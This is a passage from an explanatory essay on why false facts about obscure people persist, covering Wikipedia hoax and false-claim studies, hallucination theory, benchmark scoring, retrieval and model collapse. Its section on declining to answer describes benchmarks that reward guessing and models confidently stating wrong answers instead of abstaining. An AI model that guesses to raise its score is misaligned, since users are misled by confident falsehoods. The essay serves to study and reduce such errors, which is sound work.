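In these figures, an error counts as corrected only if editors removed the citation or put a warning in the main text. A warning in the reference list didn't count, so readers who checked the footnotes could see that some of the "uncorrected" errors had been flagged.

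A program called RetractionBot adds many of those footnote warnings. Once it had flagged a citation, editors corrected it at 2.34 times the rate of otherwise similar unflagged citations. Editors also corrected citations faster when the paper was free to read, and more slowly when other scientists had cited it heavily, perhaps because people hesitate to challenge such papers. These are associations, since the bot's flags weren't assigned at random, but it makes sense that editors fix more errors when a program points them out.

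The number of people who had edited a page had no detectable effect on how quickly it was corrected. Pages in more of Wikipedia's subject categories were corrected faster, and the researchers suggest that experienced volunteers use the categories to find articles that need work.

Wikipedia's citations of the retracted papers took years to correct, even though the papers were on a public list. Most invented details about obscure figures are on no such list, so a bot would have nothing to match them against. For example, no journal will issue a retraction notice for the imaginary schoolteacher's moss handbook. A reader might still notice a detail that is obviously absurd.

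### Errors that the hoax count leaves out

Kumar and colleagues studied only hoaxes that editors had already caught and deleted. Their finding that editors flagged 90% within an hour therefore leaves out any hoaxes that were still undetected.

This detection bias affects the two ends of the table very differently. If another 2,000 hoaxes had gone uncaught for more than a year, including them would lower the share flagged within an hour from 90% to about 82%, so editors would still have caught most hoaxes quickly. But the share lasting over a year would rise from about 1% to nearly 10%. Nobody knows how many hoaxes remain undiscovered, though the article on the popcorn entrepreneur was one until the classifier found it.

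Recent hoaxes bias the figures in the same direction. A hoax written six months before the researchers collected their data could be in the dataset only if editors had caught it within those six months.

The study also leaves out false facts inside otherwise accurate articles, because Wikipedia has no tag for marking a single sentence as a hoax. The moss handbook would be an error of this kind. In late 2007, the philosopher P. D. Magnus tested how long such errors last by adding small false claims to articles on philosophers and recording what happened to them (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, Magnus 2008).

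Magnus's raw data, *Fibs in Wikipedia*, cover 36 false claims. Within 48 hours editors had removed 15, marked three as needing attention, and done nothing about the other 18. Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, gives a median response time of two hours and 15 minutes, which can only be the median for claims that got a response, since half got none in two days.

Editors removed a story about a drunken Hegel running naked through the foyer of a house, but left in false claims that Kant's friends had passed his poems around in manuscript and that the logician A. N. Prior had drafted a book that was now apparently lost. They also missed a false account of Salomon Maimon, a much less famous contemporary of Kant, dying after a duel. Editors didn't consistently catch the lurid claims and miss the dull ones, but readers have little reason to object to a modest claim about a missing manuscript.

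Editors could remove some of the claims without recognizing that they were false. Anderson attributes the removal of 20–25% of the claims to editors on "vandal patrol", who can find one bad edit and then check the same user's other changes. One editor, who gave no reason, removed the claims about George Santayana, Norman Malcolm and Thomas Hill Green, each about five hours after Magnus added it. When a blogger adds one sentence about a moss handbook, and believes it, there are no other bad edits to lead an editor to that sentence.

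An earlier test was more encouraging. According to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006), Professor Alexander Halavais planted errors as minor as a false Oscar for film editing, and volunteers removed them all within three hours. Finding one error may have led them to the others. Magnus had tried to prevent this in his own experiment by making his edits harder to connect. When he repeated that experiment for *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023), he got "surprisingly similar results", even though Wikipedia and its editors had changed a great deal.

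### Little-read articles and small editions

Even Magnus's lesser-known philosophers have more readers than most obscure figures. Anderson reports that corrections took about twice as long on articles that weren't high-profile. That is some evidence that obscurity slows correction, but it comes from a handful of articles and again covers only claims that editors dealt with.

Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, measured damage by how many times people viewed it as well as how long it lasted. The Signpost's *Vandalism study* (2007) reports their estimate that editors repaired about half of all damage on the first or second page view. Two views take less than a day on an article viewed three times a day, but about two months on one viewed once a month. The estimate mostly concerns obvious vandalism, and it leaves out damage that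 nobody noticed, because the researchers identified damage by looking for edits that were later reversed.

More readers don't necessarily mean more maintenance, either. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people viewed an article and how often they edited it. This is consistent with the hoax study, where views were only weakly linked to survival, and with the study of retracted papers, where extra editors had no detectable benefit. Readers can correct an error only if they can recognize it, and a hundred more people could read about the moss handbook without any of them knowing what a Victorian publisher had in its catalogue.

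Specialized articles may have knowledgeable readers, but few of them. In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, the study's lead researcher, Haohan Shi, said that many of the retracted papers were cited on specialized pages and warned that ordinary readers may believe a retracted paper's claims.

Obscure subjects may at least attract fewer deliberate hoaxes. Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, compared 83 hoaxes with all the real articles created on the same days. They used the pages that each article linked to as a rough guide to its topic, and compared traffic to those pages in the week before the article's creation with traffic in the week after. For 75 of the 83 hoaxes, traffic leaned further towards the week before than it did for the average real article.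 (The published confidence interval for the size of the difference is much too narrow for 83 articles, but 75 out of 83 is hard to put down to chance.)

Hoaxers may therefore prefer topics that are already getting attention. The sample isn't typical, because the public list it came from includes only hoaxes that went undetected for over a month or that the media covered. If the pattern is general, hoaxers are unlikely to target a forgotten schoolteacher. But a model can still hallucinate a book by her whenever somebody asks about her, no matter how few other people are interested.

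All these measurements come from English Wikipedia, which has far more editors than most other editions. In smaller editions, a few users can gain control over what stays in, as Shi and colleagues note, citing a comparison by Kharazian, Starbird and Hill of the Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions. Misinformation can then persist because those users want to keep it. That comparison was qualitative and didn't produce a median lifetime to compare with the English figures. Even on Chinese Wikipedia, a large edition, Zhemao kept adding invented Russian history from 2019 until 2022.

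## Why and how often models err about people with few sources

Wikipedia's editors can delete a false sentence once they find it, but when a model hallucinates there may be no stored sentence to delete, because the model can produce a different falsehood each time somebody asks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

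### Facts that follow no pattern

Models rarely misspell words or get the capital of France wrong, because both the spellings and the fact appear many times in the training data. An obscure figure's birthday doesn't. A model could have learned the person's village, religion and occupation without having any reason to prefer 9 March to 10 March. Unless a document in the training data gives the date, or narrows it down as a baptism register might, the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong.

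The singleton rate helps estimate how often this will happen. It is the share of all statements of one kind of fact, such as birthdays, that give a fact found only once in the training data. If the data give Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two village postmasters once each, the singleton rate is two in ten, or 20%.

Alan Turing saw what such a count can reveal, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate treats the share of observations that occurred exactly once as the probability that the next observation will be something new. To see why, imagine that each of the ten statements in turn was the last to arrive. If it was one of Einstein's, four others had already given the same date. Only the postmasters' birthdays would have been new, so the eleventh statement has roughly a 20% chance of being about somebody who isn't in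 the first ten. (Ten statements are far too few for a good estimate, but training data contain vastly more.)

The singletons are therefore a proxy for people who are missing from the data. Even a model that had memorized the facts about both postmasters perfectly would have to guess about someone who isn't in the data.

### The theorem and its assumptions

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) turned this reasoning into a theorem about base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained further to be useful assistants. They deliberately chose conditions that favor the model, assuming that the training documents are an independent random sample, that each contains at most one fact, and that every fact is true. They also assume that no unseen fact is far more probable than the others.

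The most important assumption is that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that a piece of information it produces once in a million times also appears about once in a million times in ordinary text. Training pushes base models towards this because it rewards them for matching the text. Ordinary text about people often gives birth dates and rarely says that the writer doesn't know. A model that matches the text will therefore supply dates about as often as the text does, even for people who never appeared in its training data.

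Under these conditions, the share of the model's facts that are false is at least about the singleton rate, minus any miscalibration and some usually small terms. The original theorem covered a model writing freely, with no question to answer. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions, and to training data that sometimes answer "I don't know". They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

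error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *w* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures miscalibration.

For birthdays, *w* is 364. If 20% of the examples are singletons and there are a billion examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point. A perfectly calibrated base model must get at least 19% of the answers wrong, which is why Kalai and colleagues use the simpler rule that 20% singletons means at least about 20% errors. With only a million examples, the third term grows to about 12 points and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. They also proved that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about the singleton rate, so with enough data the guaranteed minimum is close to the lowest rate such a model can achieve.

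A more general argument connects writing true statements with recognizing them. Any model that writes text can also classify statements as true or false, if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when classifying, again minus miscalibration and a small term. If the training data contain neither the schoolteacher's real birthday nor an invented one, the model can't tell them apart, so a calibrated model will also get the birthday wrong when writing.

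The 20% in the example is an average over questions that appear in the same proportions as in the training data, so the many questions about Einstein lower it. If the data instead came from a county's parish registers and every birth date appeared exactly once, the singleton rate would be 100%. Nearly every further entry would be about someone new, and a base model would get nearly all of those dates wrong.

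The theorem assumes error-free training data, but real data contain errors, so real models may do worse. In the moss handbook example, once three web pages repeat the claim, it is no longer a singleton, so the copies can lower the singleton rate while making the data less accurate.

The theorem also does not account for every hallucination. Models have often invented books and articles, even though real publications tend to appear in many catalogues and reference lists. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong, and suggested that limited capacity might be the cause.

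Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in models small enough to control. They first trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. A false-record rate well below 100% is consistent with the theorem because the models also became less well calibrated.

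They then trained four small, older language models on 10,000 invented biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts were singletons. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut one model's hallucinations by about 40% when it wrote biographies freely, because repetition steers the model towards facts it has learned well. Its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers asked about a named person. Repetition would therefore probably not help somebody who asks about the schoolteacher by name, unless her biography was one of those repeated.

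### Declining to answer

A model can avoid the theorem's minimum error rate by saying "I don't know". Suppose the training text answers a type of question 90% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 10%. A model that always declines makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because it declines far more often than the text does. Its *δ* is 0.9, which puts the minimum below zero, so the theorem no longer requires any errors.

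Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a list of stored answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, though few people would want to use it. Because language models can also abstain, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

Developers can teach a model to decline to answer during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. But the benchmarks they use to compare models mostly discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. On a test of a thousand unknown birthdays, a model that guessed every time would average about three points and 997 errors, while a model that always said "I don't know" would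 score zero, so a developer choosing by score would pick the model that guessed.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in what years the Mexican leader Santa Anna was vice president. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 63.2%. Counting only right answers therefore favors o4-mini, even though it gave far more wrong answers.

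The researchers then told GPT-5-mini to give its best guess every time. It almost stopped declining. Its right answers rose six percentage points to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. GPT-5-mini had evidently been declining mostly when it was unlikely to be right, and a rule that rewards guessing would have led it to answer those questions anyway.

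They also tested a simple safeguard on four stronger models. Each model answered every question twice, compared the answers, and declined to respond if they differed. The table shows percentages of all questions before and after the safeguard. These were calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put some of them off by a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
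| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The safeguard cut errors by a third or more in every model, and by about two-thirds in three of them. It also lowered every model's accuracy, which would lower their scores on most leaderboards.

The check works on guesses because independent guesses tend to differ, as DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays did. It would be less useful against a falsehood the model had learned from its training data. If several pages in that data described the moss handbook, the model might mention the book both times and pass its own check.

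The researchers' preferred remedy is to state the penalty for errors in the question. For example, a model might be told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "I don't know" scores zero. At exactly 75% confidence, the expected gain from answering (0.75 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 3), so answering raises the expected score only above that level. The four models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better to decline every question.

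### How accuracy falls with rarity

Researchers had measured the link between rarity and error before the theorem explained part of it. The models they tested are long out of date, but the tests remain useful because they varied how well known the subject was.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of its day, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. Even ten may overstate what the model had to learn from, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

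Questions about rare subjects might simply be harder, so the researchers also tested people, giving them the background text. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents. The researchers then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell significantly on questions that had originally had many documents, which is good evidence that the documents themselves improved accuracy.

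*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts such as a person's occupation, father or place of birth, and used Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with six billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) got 15% right, and the much larger GPT-3 got only 19%. Larger models had mostly learned more about popular subjects. Some of the right answers were probably good guesses, since a name can suggest a nationality. A similar guess might put the schoolteacher in the right country, but it won't produce the title of a book.

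The drop was steeper in full biographies. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. They split each biography into statements with one piece of information each, usually a few dozen, and had people check these against Wikipedia. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests. In the biographies it did write, Wikipedia supported 58% of the statements on average. The figure was about 80% for the people who appeared most often in training data and 16% for the rarest.

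Statements near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning. Biographies tend to open with a person's nationality and profession, which many documents mention, and an early mistake can lead to later ones. Checking the first two sentences of a biography written by a chatbot is therefore a poor way to judge the rest.

Wikipedia leaves things out, so a statement it doesn't support may still be true. This probably makes the score for rarer people look somewhat worse than it should. But even the rarest person in the test had a Wikipedia page, which most obscure figures don't have.

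*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found the same decline in accuracy from well-known subjects to obscure ones in every model it tested. Even on the best-known subjects, GPT-4 correctly answered only 48% of the general questions and 16% of those in the academic category.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Current models have learned far more facts than earlier ones and decline to answer more readily. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures both by testing factual recall across professional and academic subjects, without web search. Its questions aren't specifically about people. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 25% (10 of 40).

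The overall score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and leaves out refusals. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones.

Models have improved quickly since then. Artificial Analysis once listed a top accuracy of 57%, for GPT-5.5, and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. It now lists an accuracy of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 and a hallucination rate of 4% for two Gemini 4 models. The firm has revised the test, so part of the change may come from different questions or scoring.

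The hallucination rate can mislead on its own. In a listing from between those two, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. This means the model declined about 99% of the questions it didn't get right. That is admirable, but a model could do it while knowing almost nothing, so accuracy, errors and refusals all need reporting.

For the schoolteacher, whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the facts matters more than its accuracy. Developers can't train a model on documents that nobody has digitized or that no longer exist, so the best a model can do on many questions about her is decline to answer.

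Rare subjects are also hard to test, because the researcher needs to know the right answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist, so any confident description must be wrong. It found that models treat these invented concepts much like rare real ones. If the same is true of people, a researcher could easily estimate how far to trust a model on a real Victorian schoolteacher by asking it about several made-up ones. A refusal would also be weak evidence about whether somebody existed. A careless reader could take "I can find no record of her" as proof that she never existed, a mistake Barnhart avoided when he left four doubtful botanists off his list.

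The form of the question also matters. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models on questions about little-known and invented artworks and research papers. Models declined substantially more often when the question called for a short answer than when it called for a long piece of writing. A model may therefore decline to answer "When was she born?" but invent a date when asked for a full biography.

*HalluHard* also compared models that reason at length before answering with models that reply directly, and more reasoning didn't reliably make a model more cautious. GPT-5.2-thinking declined to answer significantly more often than GPT-5.2, especially on little-known subjects, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern.

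Two other tests come closer to historians' own work. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) uses the Chinese imperial examination to assess models' skill at historical research. *AIstorian lets AI be a historian* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates biographies of *jinshi*, men who had passed the highest level of that examination. Information about their lives is often scattered in fragments across several documents. The system draws on a knowledge graph, a database of people, places and the links between them, and reduced the hallucination rate by 47.6% compared with existing methods. It would still produce about 52 hallucinations for every 100 from the older methods.

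### What search can and cannot fix

Search helps most with rare subjects, as long as some page contains the fact and the search finds it. On PopQA questions about the least popular subjects, a small model (2.7 billion parameters) with a search tool outperformed GPT-3 without one.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* also examined how GPT-3's answers changed when it was given the single best-matching paragraph from Wikipedia. The paragraph turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of all the questions and a right answer into a wrong one on another 10%. It contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases where it helped but only 14% of those where it hurt, so the harm came mostly from bad search results.

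Web search didn't remove the effect of rarity either. PerplexityAI, the only system in the *FActScore* test that searched the web, had the highest overall score, at 71.5%, but its score for the rarest people was about half its score for the most common. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported statements and found that 13 contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. For instance, it called the baseball player Eric Hacker Pitcher of the Year when, according to Wikipedia, he was Pitcher of the Week.

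Better models can avoid such mistakes because the correct information is available when they answer. Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no statistical reason for a model to contradict a text it has been given, since it's possible to check answers against the text and discard any that don't match.

That check doesn't help if the text itself is wrong. One of the 30 statements was that the 2014 film *Kick* had brought its director, Sajid Nadiadwala, various awards for a first-time director, when he had won only one. The error was in Wikipedia, where a sentence mentioned several awards and cited a news article that didn't support it. The people checking PerplexityAI's answer noticed the error only because a table on Wikipedia gave the right number. If the table had been missing or had contained the same mistake, they would have marked the statement as supported.

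A page about an obscure figure may have no table to check it against. If a model finds the blogger's post about the moss handbook, mentions the book and links to the post, it is reporting its source correctly, and comparing the answer with the page will reveal no error.

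## What retraining on model output does to rare facts

The blogger's post about the moss handbook could also end up in the training data of later models. Researchers have run small versions of this retraining loop since about 2023, and their best-known finding is model collapse, which starts with the loss of rare content. True facts about an obscure figure are therefore at risk, but we can infer much less about what happens to false claims.

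### How rare facts drop out

Statisticians call the uncommon outcomes at the edges of a distribution its tails. In text about people, Einstein is near the middle and the schoolteacher is far out in a tail. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early stage of collapse, when models begin to lose information about the tails, and a late stage, when their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

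They trace this to three sources of error. The main one is sampling, because any finite batch of generated text omits some things by chance, and the next model can't learn what was omitted. Some models are also too simple to represent the data, just as a single bell curve can't represent data with two peaks. Finally, training is imperfect, so a model can fit the data poorly even when a better fit was possible. These errors can add up over generations of models.

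Sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a model has learned a collection of a million documents so well that it reproduces every claim exactly as often as it appeared there, and a developer uses the model to generate a million new documents for training the next one. A claim that appeared once in the original collection has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each new document. The chance that it appears in none of them is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, a lost claim can come back only by chance.

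Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly this loss happens over many rounds of retraining. The table uses their formula to give the chance that a claim remains in a large collection.

| Appearances in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
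| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

How long a claim lasts is roughly proportional to how often it appeared at the start. Suresh and colleagues conclude that relatively common words and phrases could last for very many rounds of retraining. Facts that appear only once, the ones the singleton rate counts, mostly disappear within the first few rounds.

### The bell curve

The other standard example starts with 100 random values drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Their mean and variance (a measure of spread) define a new bell curve, from which 100 new values are drawn, and the process repeats.

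The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A sample's own mean is always at least as close to its values, by this measure, as the true mean is, so the calculated variance tends to come out slightly too small. With *n* values, the expected result is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance, as Turgeman and Tirer (2026) note in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. With 100 values, each round therefore keeps an expected 99%, and 100 rounds keep 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. (It's no coincidence that 37% has come up twice. Both calculations multiply 1 − 1/*n* by itself *n* times, which gives roughly 37% for any large *n*.)

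This 37% is an average over many repetitions of the experiment, and a few runs that keep far more variance than most pull it up. The median run keeps only about 13% of the variance. Statisticians often correct for the shrinkage by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they calculate the variance. The average then stays at 100%, but the median run still falls to about 36% after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, even with this correction, the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the mean drifts further and further from the true one.

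The tails shrink much more than the variance does. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, a value extreme enough to have turned up once in 370 draws will turn up about once in 1.4 million.

### The jackrabbit experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they split that text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a dataset of the same size as the original, which they used to train the next generation, and so on for nine generations.

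They measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had brought it down from 115 to 34. In later generations trained only on generated text, it was 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also got a random 10% of the original articles, the damage was minor.

One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers. The original model's continuation was already unreliable, since it described an 18th-century church "which dates from the late 19th century". By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

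With each generation, the models produced more text to which the original model would have given a high probability, as we would expect if the tails were disappearing. But they also produced more text that the original model would almost never have generated, so the loop was adding errors as well as losing facts. The researchers measured these errors in bulk and didn't follow any particular false statement through the generations.

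The experiment probably exaggerates how quickly rare content would disappear in practice. The researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones. The model they used, OPT-125M, is also tiny by current standards. Most importantly, the existing web remains available when developers train new models.

### Keeping the original data

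In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of retraining on model output. In each round, they either replaced the earlier data with the latest model's output or added that output to everything collected before. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a large set of simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse at predicting held-out stories when the data was replaced, but did as well as the first model or better when it accumulated.

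Because the accumulating models had more data to learn from, the researchers also tried replacing the stories with ever larger sets of generated ones. Performance still got worse, although more slowly, so the amount of data couldn't explain the difference.

They then proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If *E* is the expected error of the first model, which trains only on real data, the error after *n* rounds is

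replacing: *E* × *n*

accumulating: *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

With replacement, each round adds the full noise of a new batch, but with accumulation, the *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives. This divides its noise by *i* and the squared error it causes by *i*². The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times the original with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation.

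*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites an earlier finding that an estimate made only from a fitted model's output usually has twice the variance of one made from the real data. The formula for replacement also gives twice the variance in the second round, while the formula for accumulation gives 1.25 times.

In Turgeman and Tirer's version of the bell-curve example, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true figure if the original 100 values stay in the pool, no matter how many rounds follow or how much generated data they add. If every new batch also contains a fixed share of real data, however small, the estimates eventually converge on the truth, even though nobody labels which values are real. Convergence slows once more than half of each batch is generated, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as the generated share approaches 100%.

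### Why researchers still disagree

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which also used regression, found that when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the training set may stop improving the model. This result is more pessimistic than that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues but doesn't contradict it, because an error can stay below a fixed limit without shrinking as data is added.

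Many of the disagreements in this field come from differing definitions. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled over five rounds and then leveled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, since the error had stopped rising. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses another definition, under which a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data.

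*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under the usual assumptions, accumulation prevents collapse for a broad class of statistical models, even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly despite accumulation.

The kind of synthetic text may matter more than the amount. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training and found that adding model-written paraphrases of existing text could help substantially. Textbook-style material written from scratch by a model often made performance worse, even when mixed with a lot of natural text. This makes sense for rare facts, since a faithful paraphrase of an article about the schoolteacher would still mention her, while a model's own chapter on Victorian schools almost certainly wouldn't.

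Most of the reassuring results concern average error, which can stay low while rare content disappears. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a hint of this when they trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories. Their language experiment couldn't have detected a similar loss of obscure people, because stories for kindergarteners don't contain any. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also written the "original" stories.)

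Counting outputs by category can also miss losses within a category. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators on mixtures of real pictures of clothing and model output, some of which they had deliberately distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Similarly, a language model could keep producing many biographies of Victorian schoolteachers after losing the facts about real ones.

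Schaeffer and colleagues think the popular fear of useless future models is overblown, but they still expect that "real tail data and modes will be lost". They don't know how much will be lost or how quickly. They calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, but total collapse means that only one outcome is left, and facts about the schoolteacher would be lost long before that. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) relays a similar concern that marginalized communities and languages with little written material may suffer earlier and more severely than well-documented groups.

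*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence from models in actual use. It measured how many different claims models make about the world when people ask about the same topic in different ways. This diversity has generally increased over time, whereas collapse would be expected to reduce it. It remains lower than in web search results, however, and a model can make a wider range of claims overall and still lose facts about a particular person.

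Accumulating data would at least keep the schoolteacher's baptism record in the pool, but the record would make up a shrinking share of it. If one document in a million mentions her today and the pool grows tenfold without adding anything about her, one in ten million will mention her.

### Whether a falsehood spreads

The arithmetic so far is the same for true and false claims. With replacement, a false claim that appears in one document has the same 37% chance of vanishing in the first round as a true one. With accumulation, the blogger's post about the moss handbook is as safe as the baptism record. Collapse can therefore explain how rare truths disappear, but not why a particular falsehood would outlast them. To explain that, we need to know how often people and models copy the falsehood compared with any competing claim.

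A Pólya urn is a simple way to illustrate this, though its numbers aren't estimates for the real web. It starts with a few web pages that each give either the true or the false answer to a question. Each new page copies the answer from an existing page picked at random, and nobody ever deletes a page.

Suppose there is one true page and one false page at the start, and the next writer is equally likely to copy either. If they copy the false one, there are two false pages and one true page, so the writer after that has a two-in-three chance of copying the falsehood. The share of false pages gradually settles at a level that depends heavily on the first few copies.

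We can find the chance that false pages end up in the majority by imagining a stick. Suppose there are *b* true pages and one false page at the start. Cutting the stick at *b* random points gives one piece for each page. In the long run, the share of all pages that descend from each original page has the same probability distribution as the length of a piece. Let the leftmost piece represent the false page. It is longer than half the stick only if every cut falls in the right half, which has probability (1/2)*ᵇ*.

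The table compares this with a web that replaces all its pages in every round. On that web, one answer always ends up replacing all the others. A result from Suresh and colleagues implies that each answer's chance of doing so equals its share at the start.

| True pages at the start (with one false page) | Old pages kept: false pages end as the majority | Old pages replaced: only the false answer is left |
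|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 20 | about one in a million | about 5% |

A well-documented fact is therefore very safe if the old pages survive, but the falsehood doesn't disappear. With twenty true pages at the start, the falsehood settles at an average of about 5% of all pages, and has an 82% chance of settling above 1%, so some readers will keep coming across it.

The moss handbook is a worse case than any in the table, because no page says that the schoolteacher didn't write one. With no true pages, (1/2)⁰ is 1, and every page that mentions the subject repeats the false claim.

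People mostly copy what a search engine puts at the top, rather than copying each version in proportion to how often it appears, so one prominent page can produce more copies than fifty obscure ones. Models can also widen the lead of the most common version. If 60% of pages give one birthday, a model that always gives the most probable answer will give that birthday every time. Either effect can make a version with a small early lead almost completely dominant, whether it is true or false.

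The urn model also leaves out editors who delete pages and archivists who publish new documents, both of whom tend to make the record more accurate, provided somebody checks. It leaves out hallucinations too, because every new page takes its answer from an old one. An AI model that keeps making the same plausible but wrong guess about a birthday can add false pages without copying anything. If it invents a different date each time, none of them will build up a majority.

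### How many repetitions a model needs

A page in the training data affects what a model says only if the model learns from it. Researchers often study this with invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated 100,000 of them, each with a unique name and randomly chosen details such as a birth date, university and employer. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so a model that gives the right one has almost certainly learned it.

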